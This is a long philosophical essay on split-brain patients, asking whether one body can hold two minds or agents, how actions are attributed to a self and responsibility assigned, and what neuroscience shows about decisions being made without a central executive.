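According to recurrent processing theory, consciousness depends on signals looping back within perceptual areas, not on attention, report or wide broadcasting. On this theory, even a healthy person has unintegrated experiences that all belong to one mind, so a split brain could still have a single subject. Victor Lamme, who developed the theory, is one of Pinto's co-authors.

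These theories can't decide the question yet, because researchers also want to use split-brain patients to test them. The OUPblog article, for instance, presents Pinto's findings as a serious challenge to the leading theories. A theory would need strong support from other evidence before anyone could rely on it to answer the question.

In the 2020 joint review, a group that included researchers from both sides concluded that the existing evidence is insufficient to say whether a split brain contains one conscious agent or two. They warned that the answer may not be simply one or the other, and mentioned Nagel's fractional minds and partial unity as possibilities. They hoped for progress from new methods, such as having each hemisphere make free choices.

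### Schechter's two thinkers

Schechter thinks there is enough evidence to count two minds in some patients. She does not infer that they are two people. Schechter sets up the puzzle as three claims that cannot all be true:

- A split-brain patient has two minds.
- A split-brain patient is one person.
- Each person has exactly one mind.

Most philosophers have dismissed one of the first two claims as an illusion. Schechter keeps both and treats these patients as a rare exception to the rule that each person has one mind. She limits her claim about two minds to particular patients, naming P.S., V.P., J.W., L.B. and "most likely C.K.," though one genuine case would be enough for her purposes. She doubts that the claim holds for N.G., who supplied part of Bayne's evidence against two streams.

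She calls the two thinkers R and L. R is the whole patient minus the left hemisphere, and L is the whole patient minus the right hemisphere, so they share a face, a heart and a brainstem. Each has about as much brain as a person who has had an entire hemisphere removed, and such people plainly think. There is no such precedent for a hemisphere thinking on its own.

R and L are two thinkers, rather than one divided thinker, because of how their mental states affect one another. Schechter defines thinking by its causes and effects. For instance, perceptions cause beliefs, and beliefs and desires together cause intentions. These rules describe direct effects, which don't pass through action and fresh perception. Beliefs can also cause perceptions indirectly. If I believe that my hairbrush is under the bed, I look there and see it. But indirect effects like this aren't part of what defines belief,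 because almost any mental state can cause almost any other by way of the outside world.

In the patient who saw KEY and RING, seeing KEY eventually causes the belief that the word was KEY, but only because the patient sees their own finger pointing and infers the word from that. Within one hemisphere, seeing RING directly causes the belief that the word was RING. Schechter concludes that thinking happens much more within R and within L than between them.

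The philosopher Luke Roelofs questioned Schechter's distinction. Fear may depend on the brain detecting a racing heart, so parts of a single mind may also affect each other through the body. Schechter agrees that indirect effects occur within one mind all the time. But she replies that two systems are two thinkers only if each is complex enough to think without the other and they generally lack the direct effects on each other that are characteristic of thinking. A visual system and a fear response in an intact brain don't meet these conditions, since neither could think alone and they also affect each other directly.

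Some direct effects can occur between different thinkers. Krista and Tatiana Hogan are twins whose skulls and brains are joined, with a link between their thalami. Some evidence suggests that one twin can have a visual experience of what the other is looking at while her own eyes are closed, yet nobody infers that the girls are one thinker. Schechter similarly holds that the surviving pathways beneath the cortex make R and L less than fully separate but carry too little to make them one mind.

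This is her answer to the strongest evidence for integration, and it depends on the degree of integration. If the patients she names turned out to recognise objects across the midline routinely, quickly and without cues, then what R saw would directly cause beliefs in L, and she would have to stop counting two minds in them. The Bielefeld results, if they hold up, would strengthen her case.

### Two agents

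A system can produce clever movements without being an agent, so Schechter argues separately that R and L are two agents. She requires an agent to be autonomous. Read together with her account of thinking, this means that a system's own perceptions, aims and intentions must determine what it does, without another agent's intentions directly taking part.

In the KEY/RING trial, R reads the word, understands the request and moves the left hand to the key. L's intentions contribute nothing directly, and L has to look to find out what the hand has done. The same holds in reverse when L says "ring". An alien hand that closes on whatever touches it would fail the condition, because its movements don't depend on aims. The hemispheres of an intact brain would presumably fail it too, since what one perceives directly shapes what the other intends. Schechter rejects philosophers' arguments that if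 split-brain patients have two minds, everybody does.

R and L can be autonomous in this sense and still always cooperate, just as two rowers can each control their own oar and keep the boat straight. They also don't have to want different things, which helps Schechter's case, because the evidence that separated hemispheres choose independently is weak. But if R and L always pursue the same aims, her opponents could argue that there is one agent whose intentions the surgery has divided into two sets of instructions.

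Godfrey-Smith thinks the best evidence against this comes from patients who communicate with themselves. Several times, a patient's left hand tried to write the answer on the back of the right hand, and one experimenter had to say "Don't write!" He considers whether this might have been a compulsion, like the groping of an alien hand. But the finger wrote on the one surface where L could read the message by touch, not on the table or the left leg. That looks like one agent trying to inform another. This evidence may be less decisive than he suggests, because a single person who has trouble getting a word out also tries other ways to convey it, such as tracing the first letter in the air.

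### From one body to one person

The step from two thinkers to one person depends on how people tell themselves apart from others. Schechter points out that although I see many bodies, I feel only one from the inside, as when I sense where my legs are with my eyes closed, and my intentions directly move only that body. This is how I know, without any theory, which person in a room is me. Schechter calls this capacity self-distinction and says that even cats have it.

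R and L can each use this method to distinguish the whole patient from everyone else, but not to distinguish themselves from each other. Both feel the same body from the inside, so when R moves the left arm, L feels its own arm move. After the surgery, fine touch from the left hand goes mainly to R, but L still feels the arm, trunk and face, and sees the hand at the end of its own arm. L may notice that its body sometimes does things it did not intend, but nothing in its experience marks off a second thinker.

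She then argues that a person must be able to think of herself as someone whom others think about, watch and judge, as well as to think "I". This is why people behave a little differently when they believe they are alone, and why they can be embarrassed. R can be embarrassed in front of the experimenter but, as Schechter puts it, can no more feel shy in front of L than Schechter could in front of her own left hand. So R and L cannot live together as two people do, making promises, keeping secrets and quarrelling. Schechter concludes that together they are one person, because they can relate to each other only as parts of one.

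On this account, either of two agents may initiate the patient's decisions, but those decisions belong to one person, the whole patient. Whether that person is also accountable for them is a separate question.

The account fits L.B.'s remark "Guess I'm antisocial", which he made after giving three thumbs-down in a row to pictures that only his right hemisphere had received. On Schechter's reading, R judged the pictures and L spoke, taking the thumb for its own and R's judgements as signs of its own character. Someone who watched a neighbour turn down three invitations would call the neighbour antisocial, not himself.

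So "I" in this remark covers what R did as well as what L said. If it refers to L alone, L.B. was wrong, because L had rejected nobody. If it refers to the whole patient, he was right that he had given the ratings, and the conclusion about his character was a fair guess or a joke. A joke would support Schechter's view just as well, because L.B. would still be making it at his own expense. This is only one remark by one patient, but she reports that patients generally speak this way. They may say "I didn't mean to do that" or "I must have done it unconsciously", but never that somebody else did it.

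### Does "I" show that there was only ever one thinker?

The obvious objection is that Schechter's account is too complicated. If L never mentions R and uses "I" for everything the body does, perhaps that is because the patient is only one thinker, with some unusual gaps.

Schechter replies that if there were a second thinker, L would notice only some actions that it hadn't intended, because the surgery has cut L off from R's thoughts and wishes. People are used to such actions. Someone struggling with an addiction may give up a drug and take it again several times in one day, and they ask what is wrong with them rather than whether someone else is acting. Split-brain patients have even more reason to explain such actions without a second thinker, because they have lived for years with seizures they couldn't control and then had brain surgery.

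This is a good reply to the objection as it stands. If L would say "I" whether or not R existed, then L's use of the word is no evidence that R doesn't exist. It is no evidence for R either, so Schechter's case for two thinkers has to rest on the experiments, as she accepts. Anyone who finds the experiments inconclusive will see little reason to add a second thinker to explain speech that one thinker would explain as well. In her argument, the pronoun matters only when she goes on to ask how many persons there are.

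It is harder to find out what R would say. When the experimenters directed the question of who he was to P.S.'s right hemisphere, he spelled PAUL, the name he also answered to in speech. If R was a separate thinker, it evidently had no name for itself other than the patient's. This fits her claim that both thinkers identify with the whole patient, but a single thinker would also have answered PAUL.

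### Is self-distinction too much to ask of a person?

L can talk, plan, remember its childhood and feel embarrassed in front of a doctor. It seems harsh to deny that L is a person merely because L can't pick itself out from R. People with severe dementia may lose track of who they are, and few would say they have stopped being persons.

Schechter answers that self-distinction is a very basic capacity and that human life as we know it would be impossible without it. When she tries to picture people who couldn't think of themselves as objects of other people's thoughts, she imagines "rather clever cats". In her view, L can distinguish itself from everybody except R, which is why she calls L part of a person and not a mere animal. The person with dementia is a different case, because the doubt there is about whether somebody remains a person, not about where one person ends and another begins.

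In a more awkward version of the objection, Schechter compares L to a patient whose surgeon has removed the right hemisphere. That patient is certainly a person, and L has the same structure and abilities. If a surgeon removed a split-brain patient's right hemisphere, L would become a whole person without any change in what L could do. The presence of R, which L has never noticed, seems to be all that stops L from being one already.

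Schechter can accept this because her test of personhood concerns relations among thinkers. Many things people care about depend on relations to others. For example, a woman becomes the eldest surviving member of her family when an older brother dies, though she herself has not changed. But personhood seems a more serious matter than seniority, and anyone who thinks it must depend only on what a being is like in itself will reject her view. They must then choose between two people in one body, neither aware of the other, and one person with a divided mind. The first option conflicts with what the patients and their families report, and the second requires an answer to the evidence for two thinkers.

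Another possible answer is that a person is simply a human animal. Split-brain surgery does not create a second animal, so it cannot create a second person, whatever it does to the mind. Schechter sets this view aside without trying to refute it, remarking that few people manage to hold it consistently. The view would give her the same answer about persons more directly, without appealing to self-distinction.

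### Could the two learn to tell themselves apart?

R and L cannot feel the difference between them, but they might infer it. Roelofs wondered what would happen if a patient read a philosophy book claiming that he was really two thinkers. He might start to look for his "body-mate" in the movements of the other hand, and then wonder which of the two he was. Ouija boards show that some people are quite suggestible about such things, so we might expect a few patients to try this.

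Schechter grants that R and L could presumably distinguish themselves from each other on theoretical grounds; L, for example, might reason that it must be the one talking. But she denies that this would give them ordinary self-distinction, which is immediate and needs no theory. L would know about the other thinker in roughly the way people know that their bodies contain billions of bacteria, and when the left hand next reached for a tin, L would still feel its own arm reaching.

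That is convincing for someone who has just read the book, but less so for a patient who has practised for years. What begins as inference can become immediate with practice, as when people learn to feel a car's width while driving or to recognise a friend's handwriting at a glance. Suppose L came to recognise R's movements in this way, and R answered L's questions with Scrabble tiles, objected to some of L's decisions and held L to promises. They would then be doing most of what Schechter says only persons can do together, and by her test there would be a good case for counting two persons.

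She seems to allow for something like this. She writes that if L began to call R's actions "hers" and R kept "I" for its own actions, people would start to get the impression of two beings using one mouth. She reports no patient who has spoken this way. The closest recorded case is a woman whom van Wagenen operated on, who briefly referred to herself in the third person after surgery. Patients are often mute or confused in those first days, so this may have been only a temporary speech disturbance.

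## What does it mean to attribute an action to a self?

Even if Schechter is right that two agents can make up one person, we still need to explain what makes an action that person's, and whether anyone could fairly blame the person for it.

Experimenters don't ask patients to do anything blameworthy, so this case is invented. A split-brain patient has agreed to follow whatever instructions appear on a screen. The experimenter flashes "push the cup" in his left half-field, where only the right hemisphere receives it. His left hand pushes a lab assistant's cup off the table, and it breaks. Asked why he did it, the patient says he was making room for his arm. Gazzaniga describes the same sequence in Big Think's *A Tale of Two Brains, Coherent and Unified*.

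Philosophers have explained why the push is his in two broad ways. On story accounts, the self is the main character in the story that people tell about a life, and an action is mine if it belongs in my story. On answerability accounts, the self is whoever has to answer for the action. The label "locus of attribution" covers both.

### The main character of a story

The best-known story account comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (1992), he compares a self to an object's centre of gravity, the point on which the object would balance.

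A centre of gravity is the average position of an object's mass. Suppose a very light rod, 100 centimetres long, has a 1-kilogram weight at its left end and a 3-kilogram weight at its right end. Its centre of gravity lies (1 × 0 + 3 × 100) ÷ 4 = 75 centimetres from the left. Nothing in the rod is special at that point. The centre of gravity of a ring lies in the hole, where there is no material.

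Dennett calls a centre of gravity a theorist's fiction. It has no mass or colour, but it is useful, since a low centre of gravity explains why a lamp doesn't tip over. Unlike a physical thing, it can move from one place to another without passing through the points in between, as a water jug's does when someone sticks gum on the handle. Even if an engine's centre of gravity always coincided with one iron atom in its crankshaft, it would be a mistake to say that the atom was the centre of gravity.

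In the same way, Dennett argues, people make sense of a human being, including themselves, by organising what that person says and does around one central character. The selves of three people on a park bench are roughly in a row, but a neuroscientist who looks for the exact cell where one of those selves is located has misunderstood what a self is.

Dennett uses split-brain research to argue that the author of the story need not be unified. When a patient feels a pencil inside a bag with the left hand, the speaking hemisphere can't name it. But pain signals, unlike fine touch, go to both hemispheres, and some patients have pressed the point of the pencil into the palm. The speaking hemisphere can then guess at sharp objects, and the patient smiles when a guess is close. Dennett accepts Gazzaniga's view of the brain as a set of modules, and thinks everyone's modules use tricks like this.

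On this account, pushing the cup counts as the patient's action because the story that makes best sense of his behaviour has one character, and that character pushed it. It doesn't matter that the push and the explanation for it began in different hemispheres.

Dennett also compares selves to characters in novels. Conan Doyle's readers can say that Sherlock Holmes had two nostrils, because nothing in the stories suggests otherwise. But there is no fact about whether Holmes had a mole on his left shoulder blade, whereas Aristotle either had one or didn't, even if nobody will ever find out. Dennett thinks that some questions about real people also have no answer until the person settles them by acting or reflecting, much as John Updike could have settled a question about his character Rabbit Angstrom by writing another novel.

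If the patient were the author of his past in this sense, saying that he was making room for his arm would make it true. But his statement is false, because the instruction caused the push. The comparison with a centre of gravity fits this case better, since the weights fix its position whatever anyone says about it. Dennett seems to accept this about the past, since he says that people cannot undo the parts of it that are already determinate. The patient may have more freedom to settle questions about his character, such as whether he is a clumsy man.

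### Several characters in one body

If selves are characters, one body could have several. Dennett and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey explored this possibility by meeting people diagnosed with multiple personality disorder, now called dissociative identity disorder (Braude 2009). In this condition, two or more personalities seem to take turns controlling what the person does, often with gaps in memory between them.

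Humphrey and Dennett (1989), in *Speaking for Our Selves*, explain multiple personality disorder by comparing a person to a country. A president speaks for the United States without doing everything the country does. They suggest that a child similarly tries out several versions of who she is, and that one usually becomes her "Head of Mind", the spokesman who represents her to herself and to others. In a case they partly reconstructed, a girl they call Mary, whose stepfather abused her, could not fit her experiences into one version, so several survived and spoke for her at different times.

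Humphrey and Dennett listed what it would take for a person to have several selves. Each self must have only indirect access to the others' memories and thoughts, and must claim the person's current actions as its own. It must also convince other people, because selves exist mainly for dealing with them. Humphrey and Dennett knew of no case that had met every test, and relatives and colleagues had often noticed nothing very peculiar before the diagnosis. Reported cases had risen from 200 by 1980 to about 4,000 by the end of the decade, and they called the diagnosis a fad in one part of psychiatry. They still concluded that there could be as good grounds for crediting some patients with several selves as for crediting anyone else with one, even where a therapist had helped to create the selves. This follows from their theory, which treats a self as something like a fictional character, and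 a character can have two authors.

By these tests, a split-brain patient usually has one self. He has only one spokesman, he claims the push as his own, and his family deals with one character. Schechter also counts one person, but for a different reason. She asks whether two thinkers could tell themselves apart, while Humphrey and Dennett ask how many spokesmen there are.

If a self is an abstraction from the stories told about a person, as Dennett holds, the right hemisphere poses a problem. In most patients it can't tell a story, so it could choose, act and recognise faces without having a self. Dennett can reply that other people may tell the story for it. He allows that after some operations, observers can make sense of a patient only by assuming two selves. The number of selves might then depend on what the observers are trying to explain. One self may be enough to explain a patient's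 daily life, while two may work better for the KEY/RING trial. Nagel thought it absurd that a second mind should appear when a patient sits down in front of a screen. This is less absurd if selves are abstractions, because a change in their number need not mean that anything new has appeared in the patient.

### A story that comes true

The American philosopher David Velleman agrees with Dennett that people invent the character they play, but he denies that this makes the character unreal. His argument in *Self to Self* (2020) starts from one of Dennett's examples.

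Dennett imagines a robot that produces a running autobiography of a character named Gilbert. If someone hits the robot with a baseball bat, the story soon includes an attack on Gilbert. If someone locks the robot in a closet, it calls for help, then sends whoever lets it out a thank-you note signed "Gilbert". Dennett stipulates that the robot isn't conscious and has no self, so Gilbert is only a character.

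Velleman points out that in this example the story depends on events but never affects them. A robot that can do all this could also announce that it was going into the closet, and then go in because it had said so. People do this too, as when someone pottering around the office at the end of the day says "I'm going home" to get themselves out of the door.

To use invented numbers, one routine in the robot might pull it towards a closet to fetch new batteries with a strength of 5, while another pulls it towards the library to collect a book with a strength of 4. The robot also tends to make its movements match its story, which adds 2 to whichever destination it names. If it says "I'm going to the library", the library wins by 6 to 5, and if it names the closet, the closet wins by 7 to 4. Either statement would come true, so Velleman says that the part of the robot that tells the story really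 decides. It chooses the continuation that makes the most sense given the robot's motives and circumstances, and he thinks that this is what it is to act for reasons. But if the batteries were so low that their pull rose to 9, the robot would go to the closet whatever it said, and "I'm going to the library" would resemble a resolution that a weak-willed person fails to keep.

On Velleman's account the self has effects, because he identifies it with the narrator, the part with the deciding influence on what the robot does. The name "Gilbert", however, refers to the whole robot, and the story's description of Gilbert as an agent who decides where to go is both invented and true.

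Velleman draws some of his evidence from the multiple personality cases. Patients reportedly change their walk and handwriting when they switch personalities, and he argues that this would be strange if the story only described what the body did. But one brain system might control both the speech and the walk for a time, without either causing the other. He also cites research in which people who had predicted that they would vote turned out at a higher rate than average, but people who are keen to vote may simply be more likely to say they will. Experiments on emotion are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed what people believed about their feelings. People who attributed their anxiety in unfamiliar company to something other than shyness acted less shyly.

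In the case of the cup, the patient explained the movement only after his hand had made it, so his story came too late to influence what he did. Velleman could say that the patient pushed the cup, since his name refers to the whole man, but that he didn't govern the push by telling his story.

The false explanation might still affect what he does next. After saying that he was making room for his arm, he might rest it on the table. Experimenters could test for this in patients who stand up on a silent command and say that they want a drink. If those patients then get a drink more often than patients who gave some other reason, their false explanation for standing up will correctly explain why they got a drink.

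Velleman's narrator is the closest thing in these accounts to a decision point. But it chooses between motives that it did not produce, and its choice does not always determine what the person does. The cup example shows that a person can act intelligently without it.

### Whoever has to answer

Answerability accounts go back to John Locke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*, he defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places. He also called "person" a forensic, or legal, term because people use it to assign actions and the credit or blame for them.

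For Locke, consciousness connects an action to a person. If I am conscious of having done something, it is mine, and someone may justly reward or punish me for it. Having the same body or the same soul is not enough. If Socrates awake had no consciousness of what Socrates asleep had thought, Locke says, punishing Socrates awake for those thoughts would be like punishing a man for what his twin did. He also imagines two separate consciousnesses in one body, one active by day and the other by night, and suggests they would be as distinct as Socrates and Plato.

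A split-brain patient resembles this example, except that the two consciousnesses would be active at the same time. If the right hemisphere supports conscious awareness of the instruction and the push, and the left does not, then by Locke's rule one person broke the cup and another explained it, so it would be unfair to blame the one who is talking. Locke therefore seems to count two persons where Schechter counts one. The patient's case is less clear than Socrates's, though, because the patient saw and felt his arm move and was unaware only of the instruction and the aim.

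Locke also discusses a man who commits a crime while drunk and remembers nothing. He says courts punish the man because witnesses can prove what he did, but he can't prove that he was unconscious of it. Locke expected God to know the truth and to hold nobody to account for what they know nothing of. The split-brain patient has better evidence than the drunk man, because the experimenter's records show that the instruction appeared only on the left. Even a human court could therefore take the patient's ignorance into account.

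The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt tried to distinguish a person's own actions from his other actions by his attitudes toward his motives. In a 1971 paper on free will, he noted that people not only want things but also want some of their desires, and not others, to move them to act. He used the word "wanton" for a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them it acts on. His best-known example is an addict who desperately wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt remarks, as quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College, that such an addict can meaningfully say that "a force other than his own" makes him take it.

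This seems to invite a regress, because the addict could also have a desire about his desire about his desire. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, Frankfurt answers that a person can identify with one of his motives so decisively that the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels.

Suppose the experimenter shows the patient a recording of the screen and asks whether he wanted to be moved by instructions like that one. He will probably say yes, since he came to the laboratory to follow them. The push is then his because he identifies with the motive behind it, even though he was wrong about what that motive was. The woman whose left hand pulled off the dress she was putting on would reject that movement, although both movements may have begun in processes the patients could not report.

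Frankfurt's test is harder to use on a split-brain patient than on an addict, because it assumes that the person takes sides from a single point of view. An experimenter who asks the patient aloud learns which motives the speaking hemisphere endorses. If the right hemisphere also supports attitudes towards its own motives, it might endorse the movement that the patient disowns in speech. P.S. could spell out a job or a mood with his tiles, but nobody has asked a right hemisphere which of its desires it wants to act on. Ismael's *On Being Someone* (2014) uses a looser test, which counts an activity as ours if we could bring it under deliberate control.

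### Could anyone blame him?

An action can be someone's own without being something that others may blame them for. The philosopher Gary Watson drew this distinction in a 1996 paper, "Two Faces of Responsibility". An action is attributable to a person if it expresses what that person values or is committed to, so that a judgement of the action is also a judgement of the person. A person is accountable for an action if others are entitled to demand something different and to respond with blame or punishment. Accountability requires more, because it is unfair to punish people who had no reasonable chance to comply. A woman who gives up work she loves for a safe, dull job may be acting badly by her own standards. The choice is attributable to her, but she doesn't owe anyone an apology for it.

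Small changes to the example of the cup separate the two:

| What happens | What does the act express about the patient? | Could others blame him? |
|---|---|---|
| His left hand pushes the cup after the flashed instruction | That he follows instructions he has agreed to follow | No, because the experimenter chose the instruction |
| At home, his left hand suddenly knocks over a friend's cup | Probably nothing | No, though he would probably apologise and replace it |
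| He knows that the hand does this, and carries the friend's cup in it anyway | Carelessness | Yes, for carrying it in that hand |
| His left hand picks out and smashes the cup of someone he has quarrelled with | Malice, if a motive confined to the right hemisphere counts as his | This depends on how many agents he contains and whether they share responsibility |

The last case is imaginary but plausible, since Sperry's patients recognised people with the right hemisphere and reacted to them with feeling. If the patient is a single agent, he acted out of malice and then gave a false reason, as many people without brain damage have done. If Schechter is right that there are two agents, one of them chose to smash the cup, and the other had no chance to prevent it. A court could not fine or imprison only one of them, because they share a body and a bank account, so Locke's worry about punishing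 one twin for what the other did would apply.

Gazzaniga argues that courts shouldn't look for the guilty hemisphere. In his 2005 book *The Ethical Brain*, he says that brains work automatically according to physical causes, while people are responsible agents. Responsibility arises when people live together, much as traffic arises when many cars share a road, and someone alone on earth would have no use for the idea. On this view, neither hemisphere broke a rule by smashing the cup, because the rule applies to the patient.

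Gazzaniga is right that no scan could find responsibility in the brain, but facts about the brain can still affect who is responsible. Responsibility exists only between people, as a debt does, yet whether I can repay a debt depends on how much money I have. Similarly, the rules for holding someone responsible take into account what that person knew and could control, which depends on the brain. For example, people don't blame a man when his arm jerks during a seizure. Facts about a split-brain patient's brain may therefore excuse the patient.

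Binns (1994), in *Affect, Agency, and Engagement*, gives social practices an even larger role. He argues against the philosopher Derek Parfit, who used divided brains to support the view that being the same person over time is a matter of degree. Binns points out that the law gives definite answers to such questions, such as whether a company is the one that took on a debt in 1962, and that it holds individuals to their past actions in the same definite way. People learn to think of themselves as the law treats them, and Binns argues that this way of thinking becomes part of what they are. After the operation, a split-brain patient still has one name, one signature and one set of promises to keep, and on Binns's account these help to make him one person.

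But social practice alone can't settle what counts as one agent. For centuries, English law treated a husband and wife as one person for many purposes, but this did not make them one agent. The practice was wrong about the wife because she had thoughts and aims of her own and could have answered for them. Anyone who thinks a split-brain patient is one person has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to the right hemisphere.

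Schechter's work suggests an explanation. Her chapter on personhood considers how people control their own conduct (self-governance) together with how they control one another's (social governance). Blame can guide someone's conduct only if he recognises that he is the one being blamed. A wife knows which of the two people in her marriage she is, but neither of the patient's two thinkers can distinguish itself from the other. If the assistant says "You broke my cup", each would take the remark as meant for itself. The assistant can therefore only blame the whole patient, whichever thinker caused the push.

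Schechter also considers the objection that self-governance requires a unified mind. But people often govern themselves by external means, as when someone who oversleeps puts the alarm clock across the room. A patient with an unruly left hand can hold it down with the right, keep it in a pocket, or ask a friend to carry the cup, even if his hemispheres have no direct access to each other's intentions. Because he can do these things, others could blame him for carrying the cup in a hand he knew he couldn't trust.

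### Can attribution create what it describes?

All these accounts face an objection. If the self is simply whatever people credit actions to, it seems they could never be wrong about who did what. Yet people do make such mistakes, as when Wegner and Fuller's students gave another person some of the credit for their own answers. Something other than the crediting must have made them wrong, and that seems a better candidate for the self.

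Locke thought that consciousness of an action makes it one's own, but he couldn't rule out that someone might be conscious of having done something that another person did. Punishing someone for such an action would be what he called a "fatal error", and he trusted in God's goodness to prevent it. But it would hardly be an error if consciousness of having done something always made the action one's own.

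The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker raises a similar difficulty for Dennett in *Making sense of ourselves* (2016). She argues that a story about oneself can't by itself explain what makes someone the same person over time, and that Dennett conceals this gap by using "us" ambiguously. When he writes that we tell stories about ourselves, "we" can't refer to the characters in those stories, because the stories are supposed to produce them.

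Dennett (2016), in *Artifactual selves*, replies that Baker overlooks fictions that are not illusions. He compares selves to dollars, which are abstractions that depend on material things without being made of any. The comparison helps with part of the objection. A piece of paper is a dollar only because people generally use such notes as money, but a shopkeeper who accepts a forged note is still mistaken, because the note fails the standard that this practice sets. Similarly, people's general practice of attributing actions to each other could set a standard that a particular attribution fails to meet.

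Other philosophers tie the self more closely to facts outside the story. Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, identifies the self with the set of dispositions that people's stories about themselves aim to describe, so a story can misdescribe it. Hiller, in *Why Narratives Can't Create Selves*, argues that even on a story account, the story must match the person's life to some degree. A professor in Oregon who told a life story about a prince in medieval Spain would not create a self by telling it. These changes answer the objection, but if there is already something for the story to get right, the story doesn't create the self. As Velleman shows, the story can still change the self.

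Attribution makes some of what the patient says about the cup true, but other parts are true or false whatever he or anyone else believes. Like the man who stood up on command, he is right that he acted but wrong about why. But if he says "I'm sorry, I'll buy you another", he takes on an obligation by saying so. He can do that only because people have a practice of making and accepting promises, and the assistant can hold him to it without knowing which hemisphere moved his hand.

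## Can there be an agent without a single place where it decides?

The patient who broke the cup can promise to replace it, although the push and the promise began in different hemispheres. If an agent needed a single place where it made all its decisions, he might not count as one. People with intact brains might not either, because neuroscientists have not found such a place in them.

### The theatre in the brain

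Descartes thought that the mind observed information from the senses at the pineal gland and sent its orders to the body from there. In *Time and the Observer* (1992), Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne argue that many scientists who no longer believe in an immaterial mind still imagine a place in the brain where everything comes together. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this imagined place the Cartesian Theatre and point out that nothing in the brain's anatomy suggests a general meeting place.

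They also argue that a theatre would explain nothing. If one part of the brain observes everything and makes all the decisions, either nobody can explain how it does this or it works by dividing the job among smaller parts. Those parts would then repeat work that the rest of the brain already does, and one could ask which of them observes and decides. If one of them does, it is like a little person inside the head, and its decisions need explaining in the same way.

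Dennett and Kinsbourne's main argument concerns time. People press a button 30 to 40 milliseconds sooner for a sound than for a flash. Sound takes about that long to travel ten metres, while light arrives almost at once, so the flash and the bang of something ten metres away produce responses at about the same moment. Experimenters can establish this because they time both responses at the button press, but the brain has no agreed point at which to time its signals. Signal A may reach one area before signal B and another area after it, and unless one area is the place where everything comes together in consciousness, neither order is the real one.

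In one visual illusion, two spots of different colours flash one after the other a short distance apart, and people see a single spot that moves and changes colour halfway. The brain can't produce the change of colour until it has registered the second flash, yet people experience the change as coming first. People therefore can't simply experience events in the order in which signals arrive at some destination in the brain.

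These arguments are mainly about where experience comes together. Dennett and Kinsbourne extend them to thought and action, writing that the brain's unifying processes are "not gathered at some central decision point". But the argument about little people works only against a centre that does everything a mind does. A stage that just let the stronger of two signals through would need no mind of its own. Whether the brain has such a stage is a question for experiments, but it might cause the delay that people show when they respond to two signals in quick succession, which usually persists after split-brain surgery.

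### Where intact brains decide

In the traditional model, the brain works out how good each option is, a central executive in the frontal lobes picks the best one, and the choice then passes to the areas that control movement. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek thinks recordings of neurons do not support this sequence. *The Vanishing Central Executive* (Cisek, 2012) describes behaviour as a continuous competition between possible ways of interacting with the world. He has called the outcome a distributed consensus, because the competition runs in several areas at once and ends when enough of them favour the same action.

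Cisek and Pastor-Bernier (2014), in *On the challenges and mechanisms of embodied decisions*, illustrate this with an imaginary mouse running towards an obstacle. At first, the directions it could take average out to straight ahead, so it has nothing to decide. As it gets closer, straight ahead becomes a bad option and the possible directions split into a left group and a right group, so the mouse has to choose while running. An animal that stopped to compare values and then planned a movement would often be too late. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier argue that brains evolved to handle choices like this by specifying, evaluating and selecting actions in parallel.

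Thura, Cabana and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions*, tested the idea on two monkeys. Fifteen tokens jumped one at a time from a central circle to one of two others, and the monkey had to reach for the circle that would end up with more. It could wait and be surer, or guess early and save time. An earlier model explains how both monkeys and people behave in this task. The evidence for each option is multiplied by an urgency signal that grows with time, and the animal commits when the product reaches a threshold, so nothing has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. With invented numbers, if the threshold is 1 and the evidence stays at 0.4, the animal commits when urgency reaches 2.5.

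The researchers recorded 736 neurons in three areas of the cortex and two parts of the basal ganglia, deep in the brain. If one system chose the target and another carried out the reach, the neurons should have fallen into separate groups, some active during deliberation and others during movement. The researchers found no such groups within any region. The regions did differ from each other, with activity in the prefrontal area mostly following the evidence and activity in the basal ganglia mostly following urgency. The pattern of activity across the cortex also changed abruptly when the monkey committed to a choice, an estimated 280 milliseconds before it moved. A decision can therefore happen at a fairly definite moment without happening in one place.

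*Turning decisions into actions* (Gail, 2022), a commentary on this study, remarks that most people probably experience deciding and acting as separate steps. That impression may be a poor guide to how the brain works, but the study used only two monkeys, and nearly all the prefrontal neurons came from one of them. The evidence for competing plans is also disputed. In an earlier experiment by Cisek's group, premotor neurons seemed to represent two possible reaches until a cue showed which was correct. Dekleva and colleagues replied in 2018 that a monkey might plan only one reach on each trial, and that averaging over many trials would make it look as if the monkey had planned both at once. In humans, the evidence comes mostly from brain scans. *Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning* (2022) cites one scanning study in which information about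 the task influenced motor areas before any movement began.

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the broadest survey so far, by the International Brain Laboratory collaboration. Twelve laboratories in Europe and the United States trained 139 mice on the same task. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned a sip of water by turning a small wheel with its front paws to bring the pattern to the middle. Mice chose correctly about 81 per cent of the time. The team inserted 699 probes covering 279 brain areas and recorded 621,733 signals. Many of these combined several neurons, but the researchers could confidently attribute 75,708 to a single neuron.

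In the tenth of a second before a mouse turned a wheel, about 4 per cent of neurons fired differently depending on whether the turn would be left or right, even when the mouse had seen the same thing and had the same expectations. These neurons were spread over the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and some of the strongest signals were in the midbrain and hindbrain, far from where a central executive would be. Only 0.5 per cent of neurons responded to the side on which a visual pattern had appeared.

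Meshulam and colleagues say the results rule out a model in which only a few brain systems handle the behaviour. However, a neuron can reflect a choice without contributing to it. Some of these neurons may have been preparing the movement, or receiving a copy of a command sent from elsewhere. If one small area made the choice and quickly sent the result to the rest of the brain, this kind of map could look much the same. In some earlier studies, animals behaved almost normally after experimenters silenced an area that carried decision signals. That suggests other areas can make the decision, but it also shows that an area can carry a decision signal without being necessary for the decision.

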